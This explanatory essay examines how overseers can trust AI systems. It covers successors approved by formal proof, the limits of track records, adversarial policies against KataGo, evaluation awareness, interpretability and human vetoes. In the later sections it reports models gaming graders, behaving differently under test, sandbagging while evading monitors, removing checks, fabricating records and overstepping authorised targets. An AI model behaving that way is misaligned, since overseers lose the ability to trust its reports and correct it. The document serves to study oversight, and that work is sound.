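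Because of Vinge's principle, an AI system designing a more capable successor can't approve the design by working out what the successor would do in every situation. It has to reason about the successor more abstractly, which is called *Vingean reflection*. Engineers can already verify that a military drone will obey certain rules of engagement. Verifying an artificial general running a whole war would be much harder, because a general has far more freedom to come up with unexpected strategies.

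The system that does the approving, the *parent*, needs to prove a statement of this form:

for every action *a*: if the successor takes *a*, then *a* serves the goal.

The parent never has to fill in *a*. Similarly, you can prove that a program which doubles whole numbers always returns an even number without knowing which numbers it will receive. Arbital describes the parent's approach as letting the successor's actions appear only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every". The same applies to what the successor will sense and to its internal states.

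One way to make the proof possible is to build a successor that acts only when it has found a proof that its action serves the goal. The parent might then reason as follows:

1. The successor's program shows that it takes an action only after finding a proof, in some logical system T, that the action serves the goal.
2. So if it takes action *a*, then T proves that *a* serves the goal.
3. Whatever T proves about such actions is true.
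4. So *a* serves the goal.

The problem is the third step. If the parent also reasons in T, it has to prove within T that T's own proofs can be relied on. Löb's theorem applies to any logical system that includes basic arithmetic, and says that for any statement S:

if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S.

Unless T can already prove a statement, it can't prove that its proof of that statement would be correct. If the parent could establish the third step for every action, it could therefore prove that every action serves the goal, including destroying the successor. Such a proof wouldn't help the parent choose between actions, and its conclusion would be false if any action didn't serve the goal.

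The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S", and we add to T the assumption that S is false. The enlarged system then proves that T doesn't prove S. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because if assuming S false led to a contradiction, T would prove S. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent. So assuming S false leads to a contradiction, and T proves S.

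The parent can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, if T proves that the weaker system is sound. That successor can then approve only successors that reason in a still weaker system. Each generation might run faster and know more about the world than the last, but it would accept fewer proofs. If the first parent starts with ten systems of decreasing strength, the line ends after ten generations.

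The designers could instead build in a rule that approves any successor that acts only on proofs in T. Their confidence in T would be part of the rule, so the parent wouldn't need to prove anything about T. This may be sensible, since mathematicians rely on arithmetic without first proving it sound within arithmetic. But the parent couldn't justify the rule by its own standards, and no later generation could move to a better logical system.

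### How far have researchers got round the obstacle?

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, sets out the problem and some technical ways around it. In one, devised by Benja Fallenstein, every generation reasons in the same system, which contains an unspecified whole number κ. If a statement about κ is provable in the system, and κ is above zero, a parent may conclude that the statement holds for κ − 1.

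Suppose the goal is that nothing goes wrong for the next κ steps. The successor takes over after one step and acts only on proofs that nothing will go wrong for κ steps after that. The parent may conclude only that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 of those steps, but adding the step it takes itself gives the κ steps it needed. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and the logic never gets weaker. However, the guarantee covers only a finite number of steps, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded the underlying puzzle as only partly solved.

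An agent that is allowed too much confidence in its successors can fail in a different way. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that it may put off an important task forever. For example, suppose the agent has to press a button, but can do so on any day. Today it proves that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it does nothing. Tomorrow's version reasons in the same way, and the button never gets pressed.

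A deadline prevents this endless delay, because on the last day there is no successor to leave the job to. So does a line of successors that weakens with each generation, for the same reason. But an agent meant to keep improving indefinitely has no last generation. *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes the dilemma that the strongest remedies for the lack of self-trust lead to contradictions, while weaker ones can lead to endless delay. It also gives a simple case in which self-trust works, but for rather fragile reasons.

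Fallenstein and Soares review this work on agents that reason about their successors by formal proof in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). They accept that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but consider these agents the best formal model available. They also report that many of the difficulties carry over to early versions of probabilistic logic, though *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents an approach by Paul Christiano in which a system can know its own probabilities to within any margin of error, but never exactly.

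The obstacle also remains for reasoners with limited computing power. *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. More recent online notes, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relax some of the idealised assumptions by considering an agent that doesn't know exactly which action will be best in future. In their model, the resulting error passes into the final result without growing, but the agent can still go wrong unless the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

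Some researchers would rather avoid the problem. A reader of *seeking collaborators*, a post about this line of research, suggested keeping the top level of the learning process fixed and letting only the system beneath it become more powerful. That might make it easier to argue that the system will have the properties people want, but it wouldn't cover an AI that rewrites itself completely.

The obstacle doesn't apply to human overseers in the same way, since they don't reason in a single fixed logical system. Their problem with present AI agents is more basic: they can't take the first step of the parent's argument. Nobody can tell from a language model's billions of numbers that it acts only when its action serves the goal. Deep Blue's developers could read its program, but even Deep Blue chose its moves using estimates rather than proofs.

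In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring self-modifying programs to attach a proof to every change, so that people can still prove things about the whole system. In practice, engineers who build coding agents that rewrite their own code have mostly kept the versions that score best on programming tests, assuming that these will also lead to the best later versions. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's test score and its potential for further improvement, so a version can do well on the tests and still be a poor choice to build on.

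## How much does a record of good outcomes prove?

Suppose an AI agent has run 30 projects, each a month long, and all of them turned out well. Its overseer can't follow its decisions, and nobody has proved anything about its design. She has only its *track record*, the observed outcomes of its past work. Past success may be a novice's best evidence about an expert, and 30 successes out of 30 sounds convincing. (It also flatters present agents, which still fail at most of OpenAI's research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.)

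### Thirty projects without a failure

If each project has the same chance *p* of failing, independently of the others, then all *n* projects succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent that fails one time in ten would get through 30 projects without a failure about 4% of the time, which is unlikely but hardly a miracle. By convention, statisticians rule out a failure rate if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the 95% upper bound, which solves

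(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. For 30 projects, the bound is just under 10%.

The bound is too pessimistic to be a best guess. An overseer who initially thought all failure rates equally likely would now estimate a 1 in 32 chance that the next project fails. She might accept that risk if a failure would waste a month's work, but not if it could ruin the company.

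To bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000, she would need about 3,000 projects without a failure, which would take 250 years if run one after another. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 projects. The test is also hard to pass, because an agent that fails on average once in 1,000 projects would complete 3,000 without a failure only 5% of the time, and even one that fails once in 10,000 would do so only 74% of the time.

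No model stays in use for nearly that long. GPT-5.6 went live on 9 July 2026, according to the news site Forkast, and OpenAI released its successor eight weeks later, along with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In that time, a customer could have finished one month-long project and most of a second. Some of the old model's record may carry over to the new one, but nobody can tell how much from the record alone.

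### Three thousand copies for a month

An overseer who can't wait 250 years might run 3,000 copies of the agent for one month. She would have the same number of results, but the formula requires independent runs, and the copies' runs may not be independent.

If every copy gets the same project, she has mostly repeated one trial. The copies share the model's regular mistakes, so a mistake that this project doesn't provoke won't appear in any of them. It would be much better to draw 3,000 different projects at random from the work she plans to give the agent. She would then learn how often it fails at such work in a month like that one.

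But all the copies run in the same month, so the overseer has made only one observation of whether something will make them all fail together. Suppose that in one month out of 20, every copy fails because of something the model can't handle, such as a change in a program it depends on. The overseer has a 95% chance of choosing a month without such a failure. She would then see 3,000 successes and conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1%, when over the long run it is 5%.

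The copies would also fail at the same time. If 3,000 human contractors each failed one month in 20 for unrelated reasons, about 150 would fail in a typical month, and their clients could plan for that. The copies would go months without a failure, and then all 3,000 would fail at once.

### Why a good investor needs 16 years

Investors face a similar problem when they try to tell a skilled fund manager from a lucky one. They often use the *information ratio*, which is the manager's average yearly return above the market's, divided by the standard deviation of those yearly differences. A manager who beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 4 points, has an information ratio of 0.5.

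The effect of luck on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of years. The *t-statistic* compares the average with the error that luck could have introduced, and after *T* years this manager can expect it to be

*t* = 0.5 × √*T*

Analysts commonly want a t-statistic of at least 2 before they believe in the skill, and this manager needs 16 years to reach it. Even after 16 years, about half of all managers this good would have a lower t-statistic, because luck is as likely to lower the average as to raise it. In any single year, the manager has a 31% chance of doing worse than the market.

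Monthly figures don't speed this up. They give the analyst 12 times as many numbers as annual figures, but each is noisier relative to the advantage it measures, and the two effects cancel out. She needs more time, or a manager who makes more unrelated bets in the same time.

A good record is even weaker evidence of skill when people choose a manager because of it. Out of 1,000 managers with no skill, about 23 would have a t-statistic above 2 after 16 years, and an investor searching for the best record would probably find one of them. Similarly, if 100 AI agents each fail one project in ten, about four of them will complete 30 projects without a failure, and those four records are the ones that will appear in advertisements.

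A fund can look excellent for years because of the risk it takes. One that sells insurance against market crashes collects premiums every year until a crash, when it may lose everything. Sixteen years without a crash are compatible with a yearly chance of a crash as high as 17%. More quiet years would lower that figure, but they wouldn't show how much the fund would lose in one.

### A champion that loses to a bad player

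In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a program with a superb record at the board game Go could still have a serious weakness. They chose KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained a new program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The new program learned only from its own side of each game, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Wang and colleagues could give KataGo's network any position and see how it responded, but they did not look at the numbers inside it. When the new program searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began by playing at random and would have lost every game against a strong version of KataGo,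 so it first faced early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first opponent that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9% of its games against the Go program KataGo playing without search. It exploited the rules for ending the game by getting KataGo to pass too early. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the opponent lost all 1,000 games.

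A second opponent, trained against the repaired program with about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo, won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo made 4,096 *visits* per move (roughly, positions examined), which made it much stronger than the best human players, the opponent still won 95.7% of the time. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the opponent won 72% of 50 games.

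KataGo's opponent won by getting it to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. Often the estimate did not reflect the danger until one move before the capture.

The opponent is weak at Go by ordinary standards, and human amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games. Without help from a computer, Pelrine then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

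### Why strength had hidden the weakness

After KataGo came out in 2019, many enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it to analyse their games. It misjudged a certain kind of position, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before they did. All that play was good evidence of KataGo's strength, but it contained very few positions of that kind.

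An average weights each kind of position by how often it comes up. If dangerous rings decide one ordinary game in 100,000, KataGo could lose every one of those games and its overall success rate would fall by only a thousandth of a percentage point. An opponent who knows about the weakness can produce a ring in nearly every game, which changes the weights completely.

Elo ratings also hide the problem. They predict that a player rated 2,000 points below KataGo would score about one point in 100,000 games. This works if strength is *transitive*, meaning that a player who beats the people who beat you will also beat you. Strength isn't transitive here, because KataGo beats human professionals, amateurs beat the new opponent, and the new opponent beats KataGo.

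A program that practises against itself can miss its own weaknesses because both sides share them, although in theory an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that nobody can exploit. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a program whose only opponent plays exactly as it does may have little reason to explore unusual positions. If its rings are never threatened, it doesn't learn to defend them. Like KataGo, the strong program ELF OpenGo had an elementary weakness. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (2025) notes that it often mishandled ladders, a pattern that beginners learn.

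KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions where the attack was already under way. The original opponent soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained that opponent further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

Tseng and colleagues retested this defence after KataGo had much more practice, and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to resist the latest attack and training an attacker to overcome the defence. The table shows how often attackers beat the defended programs.

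| Defence | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | Original, trained further again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker | 512 | 81% |

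The remaining defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, in case the old design caused the weakness. The new program played at a professional level but still lost to ring attacks.

After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the earlier attackers, which was a good record against opponents trained to exploit it. But the new attacker needed less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defended program. The shapes inside the rings varied, and what KataGo learned about one shape didn't carry over to the next, though Tseng and colleagues say humans would find them all about equally easy to handle. The defences did make attacks require more computing, particularly when KataGo searched a lot.

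Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their attackers could also practise against a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, which was a great advantage. A user who only wants a strong partner for ordinary games can still rely on KataGo's record. An overseer can likewise rely on an AI agent's record if the agent's future work will resemble its past work and nobody is trying to trick it.

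Some people try to trick AI agents on the internet through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, in the hope that it will obey them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23% for the previous model. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success. A real attacker might do better by learning from each failure, or worse if all the attempts relied on the same idea.

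A developer can search for failures instead of waiting for them, as Wang and colleagues did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes adversarial audits alongside fixed tests and monitoring. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the audits use agents with a lot of computing power and have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and fabricating records. If skilled searchers find no failures, their tests are better evidence than the same number of ordinary successes.

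### A record that two aims would share

If a shopkeeper counts the till every Friday and it is never short in ten years, that doesn't prove her cashier is honest. A cashier who steals only on other days and covers it up by Friday would leave the same record.

Bayes' rule states how far a record should change an overseer's mind about two possible aims, A and B:

P(A | record) / P(B | record) = P(A) / P(B) × P(record | A) / P(record | B)

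If A and B would make the record equally likely, the last ratio is 1 and her opinion stays where it was.

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 90% chance that a system has the intended aim, in which case it would do well on every project she checks. She gives a 9% chance to an aim that would visibly spoil one checked project in 100, and a 1% chance to the system behaving well only where somebody checks. After 30 flawless projects, her confidence in the intended aim rises from 90% to about 92%. After 1,000, she has nearly ruled out the aim that would spoil one project in 100, and her confidence reaches 98.9%. A million more flawless projects would leave it at 98.9%, because a system that behaves well only when checked would produce exactly the same results.

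More projects, or more varied ones, could make up for too few results or the wrong conditions, but they won't help with this problem if she checks them all and the system knows it. She would have to verify what the system is trying to do, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask of an AI system's builders.

The shopkeeper can also count the till on days when the cashier doesn't expect it. Suppose an overseer tests an AI system that mistakes one test in ten for real work, and misbehaves half the time when it thinks nobody is checking. Each test then has a 5% chance of exposing it. If 60 tests expose nothing, the odds that the system has the intended aim improve by a factor of about 22. But if the system mistakes only one test in 1,000 for real work, the overseer needs about 6,000 tests for much the same improvement. A cautious system could also wait until it was very sure that nobody was checking. So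 the strength of the Bayesian argument depends on how well systems can recognise tests.

### Where does the 1% come from?

A sceptic could invent other aims that fit anyone's record equally well. A friend who will betray you next Tuesday has the same record today as one who will stay loyal. You are right to ignore this possibility, because you know roughly how people become loyal, and nothing in that process would produce loyalty that ends on Tuesday.

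The same reply can be made about AI systems. Developers train a model by gradually adjusting its internal numbers towards behaviour that scores well, so some aims are much more likely to result than others. If graders score every training task, a habit of behaving badly on ungraded tasks doesn't improve the model's score, and it may require extra machinery. The overseer's 1% is therefore a claim about what training produces. It could be wrong, but it isn't arbitrary, and people can collect evidence on it.

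This reply is convincing for strange aims that training doesn't reward, but weak for an aim that training does reward. Where graders make mistakes, a model that aims for their approval will score higher than one that aims to do the job, and the two will behave alike wherever the graders judge correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to read the tests that would score it, as one would expect from a model that aims for approval, though this doesn't prove that it has that aim in general.

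Researchers at OpenAI found that a model reasoned more about graders and tests over the course of training meant to improve its capabilities. In another experiment, described on OpenAI's alignment blog, they set up a conflict between pleasing the grader and doing what OpenAI's leadership wants. They trained models on invented documents about situations in which an agent could complete its task only by secretly breaking a rule. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while the leadership wants honesty, and in the other set these are reversed. The models' honesty in later tests depended on what they thought the grader rewarded.

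That is some evidence that we should assign more than a negligible probability to a system aiming to please a grader. Nobody knows the right figure. If training produces one system in 1,000 that behaves well only when checked, an overseer with a long clean record can be 99.9% confident that her system has the intended aim. If it produces one in ten, she can be only 90% confident. The record is the same in both cases, so the difference in confidence comes entirely from what she knows about the training.

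### Can a model tell when somebody is checking?

After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards of the public version, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised its system card to say that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". One reason it gave was *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is taking a test.

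*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, including ordinary chats and programming work. Each model read the records and answered questions such as whether the output would go to a user or to somebody scoring it. A model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest.

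These scores are well above chance but far from perfect, so surprise checks can still work. They also come from asking the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Li and colleagues therefore regard their scores as an upper limit, though only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness, the ability to detect that they are being tested, to nearly the level of American models within a few months. How often models mention being tested varies from one model to the next. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found such remarks in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 but in only 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. Astra then made them much more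 often than Sol, and Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Apollo thought this made its tests of Astra less useful.

Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes an experiment on two of Anthropic's models, using a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. A tester who used only the version with the extra sentence would have thought Fable 5.1 cheated nearly eight times as often as Fable 5.2, when without the sentence it cheated less than twice as often. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

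A larger comparison found the opposite effect. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real programming work. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and in 5% to 24% of the real ones. Many seem to have guessed the test's purpose wrongly. Models respected the warnings 61% of the time when they worked out that they were supposed to, but only 23% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The test and real cases matched only approximately, but the study suggests that awareness of being tested can make a model look worse than it is.

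*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues (2026) that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Overall, the evidence shows that many present models can often tell a test from real use and that at least some behave differently as a result, so an overseer can't assume that test results carry over to real work. It doesn't show that models generally save their bad behaviour for when nobody is checking.

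### Looking inside

The easiest way to look for a model's aim is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts, but this is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. Although researchers saw less rule-breaking from Astra than from Sol overall, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught when they told it to evade their monitors.

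Researchers can also examine *activations*, the numbers that a model computes internally as it works. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in six models, a simple formula applied to these numbers could tell test prompts from real ones clearly better than chance. The activations therefore contain information about whether a prompt is a test, even if the model's output doesn't mention it.

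Changing a model's activations is more useful to the overseer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations during a test so that it behaved as it did with real users. If this works on other models, a system that behaves well only when checked would produce a different record from one with the intended aim, and each further test would help to tell them apart. However, Hua and colleagues knew which behaviour to look for because they had trained it into the model. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

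A model's internals can also show whether a bad action was a mistake. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicate it is aware at the time that it is overstepping. Such an action would appear in a record of outcomes as one failure, just as an honest mistake would, but an overseer should worry about it more. Anthropic also found that the model sometimes recognises a test without saying so.

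Each of these methods detects something specific, such as whether the model takes a situation for a test, and none reads the model's aims directly. Someone also has to think of what to look for. Wang and colleagues found a few places in one layer of KataGo's network where activations differed sharply between a ring of stones and a nearly identical group that was not a ring. They knew to compare the two because they already had an opponent that beat KataGo with rings.

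## Does a human veto over single decisions improve the result?

An overseer who can't find out what a system is aiming at may want a veto over each of its decisions. A decision then takes effect only if she agrees to it, and otherwise she replaces it with another. Although she can always accept the system's decision, the veto can make the results worse, because she has to judge when to use it and she is worse at the task than the system.

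### Errors removed and errors added

Whether her veto reduces the number of errors depends on four quantities:

- *w*, the share of the system's decisions that are wrong;
- *c*, the share of those wrong decisions that she catches;
- *f*, the share of the system's good decisions that she rejects by mistake;
- *a*, the chance that her replacement for a rejected decision is right.

The veto removes an error when the system is wrong, she notices, and her replacement is right. That happens in a share *w*·*c*·*a* of all decisions. It adds an error when the system is right, she rejects the decision anyway, and her replacement is wrong, which happens in a share (1 − *w*)·*f*·(1 − *a*). So errors fall only if

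*w*·*c*·*a* > (1 − *w*)·*f*·(1 − *a*)

Suppose the system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 of them (2%) wrong. The overseer rejects 10 of the wrong decisions (half) and 196 of the 980 right ones (20%). She replaces each with her own decision, which is right 80% of the time. This removes 8 errors and adds about 39, so the total rises from 20 to about 51.

This overseer is two and a half times as likely to reject a bad decision as a good one. But good decisions outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so about 95% of her vetoes fall on good decisions. Her vetoes would reduce errors only if she were more than 12 times as likely to reject a bad decision as a good one. If the system improved and was wrong only 0.2% of the time, she would have to be about 125 times as likely.

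The same overseer would improve the results of a weaker system. If it got 20% of its decisions wrong, she would remove 80 errors and add 32, and the total would fall from 200 to 152. Her veto helps as long as the system is wrong more than about one time in 11. A company whose reviewers improved the results of last year's system therefore can't assume that they will improve this year's, because equally good reviewers can do harm when the system makes fewer errors.

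The result also depends heavily on *a*, which the formula treats as the same for good and bad decisions. In many jobs a situation has several acceptable answers, so an overseer who rejects one good decision may well replace it with another good one. If 95% of her replacements for good decisions were fine, she would add about 10 errors instead of 39, and the veto would do only slight harm. But the cases the system gets wrong are probably hard for her too, so she may remove fewer than 8 errors.

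She could also veto only the decisions she was almost sure were wrong. She might then catch 10% of the errors and reject 0.1% of the good decisions, which would reduce the total from 20 to 18.6. This is a small gain, and she gets it only if she can reliably recognise some mistakes.

Deep Blue's team knew the machine would make one such mistake, refusing every draw when it rated its position as better, so they kept the power to accept draws. Campbell told Spicer that centuries of grandmaster practice had shown some advantages don't lead to a win, such as a rook and two pawns against a rook and one pawn on the same side of the board. The machine's evaluation didn't account for all these exceptions, and it could have prolonged a drawn game for hours.

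### When the errors differ in cost

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. In the example of 1,000 decisions, the veto adds 39.2 errors and prevents 8. It still improves the result if each error it prevents is more than about 4.9 times as harmful as each error it introduces, leaving aside the overseer's time.

That makes vetoes suitable for some rare, serious decisions. Suppose an agent occasionally proposes to delete data that nobody could restore. A wrong deletion would lose 1,000 hours of work, while a needless refusal would cause an hour's delay. The overseer can reject many more good deletions than bad ones and still save far more time than she loses. She also doesn't need much skill to find an alternative, because she can leave the data alone for now.

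Even a grave decision may be unsuitable for a veto. If a surgical system recommends an urgent operation, a needless refusal may kill the patient, just as a needless operation might. A veto improves the result when one kind of error is much less harmful than the other, usually because waiting is possible and does little harm. A chess player has to make some move, and a bad move she substitutes for the system's can lose the game as easily as a bad move the system recommends.

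Limiting the veto to grave decisions doesn't change the figure of 4.9, which depends on the overseer's and the system's abilities, not on how many decisions she reviews. But it stops her from making the other decisions worse and gives her more time for each one she reviews. People who have to approve every small step of a coding agent may soon stop reading what they approve.

### Good moves that look like bugs

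Even experts find it hard to keep *f* low. While preparing Deep Blue, its developers were often upset by a move and assumed it was a bug. Campbell told Spicer that a long investigation would then show the machine had to play it, because any other move would have lost or badly weakened its position. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who worked with the team before the 1997 match, sent them daily notes about moves he found suspicious. He was right about some of them and wrong about others. As the program grew stronger, its strange moves were almost always good.

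Benjamin's objections were still useful because the team traced each move he disliked to its cause and changed the program where they found a fault, rather than simply replacing the move. Campbell called this work slow and painful, and it took up most of his time. An overseer who has to approve a decision within minutes can't do this.

Campbell compared human judgement to a set of censors that rule out most moves before the player has examined them. The censors are nearly always right, but they occasionally rule out a good move that a program searching widely can find. This is a serious problem for a veto, because an overseer is especially likely to reject decisions she wouldn't have made herself, and those are the ones that make the system better than she is.

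Kasparov had no veto over Deep Blue, but he had to judge its moves in order to play against it. In the second game of the 1997 match, he both overrated and underrated its play. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, his Time article from about two weeks after the match, he suggested that the machine's play in that game could mark a revolution in computer science, and said that no other program had yet evaluated the position correctly. By 2005, according to Campbell, ordinary programs could reproduce nearly all of Deep Blue's moves given enough time, and sometimes chose the same move almost at once.

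Kasparov also accepted a real mistake by Deep Blue. By his own account, the machine blundered in a winning position, and sacrificing a piece "could have" saved him. But he "trusted the machine's calculations, thinking it would not miss such a continuation", and resigned. The Independent went further and said the position was a draw, probably the first he had ever resigned. According to the moves it printed, he could have brought his queen into White's position, let White take a bishop, and then forced the draw by giving check repeatedly.

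The story that a bug unsettled Kasparov concerns the first game, and part of it is true. In the forum thread where Hyatt doubted that there had been a bug, another member quoted pages from Hsu's book, *Behind Deep Blue*. A bug that the team had been chasing for over a month made Deep Blue play a losing rook move on its 44th turn, instead of the rook move it had selected, which would have prolonged the game. The game record in Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* ends with Kasparov's reply. Joseph Hoane fixed the bug that night.

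The bug's effect on Kasparov is less certain. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports that one of the designers said Kasparov took the move for a deeper strategy. Boyd, an engineer at the University of Houston, cites the writer Nate Silver's argument that the move badly shook Kasparov's confidence. Kasparov's article gives that argument little support, because he wrote that his plan had worked perfectly in the first game and that the second was the decisive one.

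The Go program AlphaGo provided a similar example in March 2016, when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that a commentator on the official broadcast said he had thought it was a mistake. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo's own model of human play put the chance of a person choosing the move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

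AlphaGo made a mistake in the fourth game and lost. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote during the game that the mistake came on move 79. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was still about 70% at that point and fell sharply only around move 87, too late to warn an overseer to veto move 79. An overseer who vetoed moves that looked wrong to human experts would have rejected move 37 and might easily have allowed move 79.

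People remember these episodes because they are striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts misjudge a stronger system. Measuring that requires experiments in which researchers know the right answers.

### People who decide with an AI system's help

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI system alone, and the two together. Many had several conditions or measures, so the experiments gave 370 comparisons in all.

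Vaccaro and colleagues put different tasks on one scale by dividing each difference in average performance by the standard deviation of the results. With a correction for small samples, this measure is called *Hedges' g*. A value of 0.5 means one group did better than the other by half a standard deviation.

People with an AI system did better than people alone (average *g* 0.64), but worse than the people or the system alone, whichever was better (average *g* −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The table splits the second comparison by which of them was better alone and by the kind of task. A decision task means choosing from a fixed set of options, and a creation task means producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image.

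| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than the AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |

The figure of −0.54 matters most for an overseer who is worse than her system. In those experiments, involving people lowered performance by about half a standard deviation compared with letting the AI system work alone. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 comparisons, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant.

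One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the system. This fits the inequality, because people who know birds can have a high *c* and a low *f*. Their explanation remains a hypothesis because the experiments did not measure *c* and *f* separately.

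In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's suggestion. This differs slightly from a veto, where the system's decision goes ahead unless somebody stops it. People may overrule a decision less often when that takes a deliberate step.

Most of these experiments predate the widespread use of language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers containing 1,955 comparisons. People with AI again did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this loss to 0.20.

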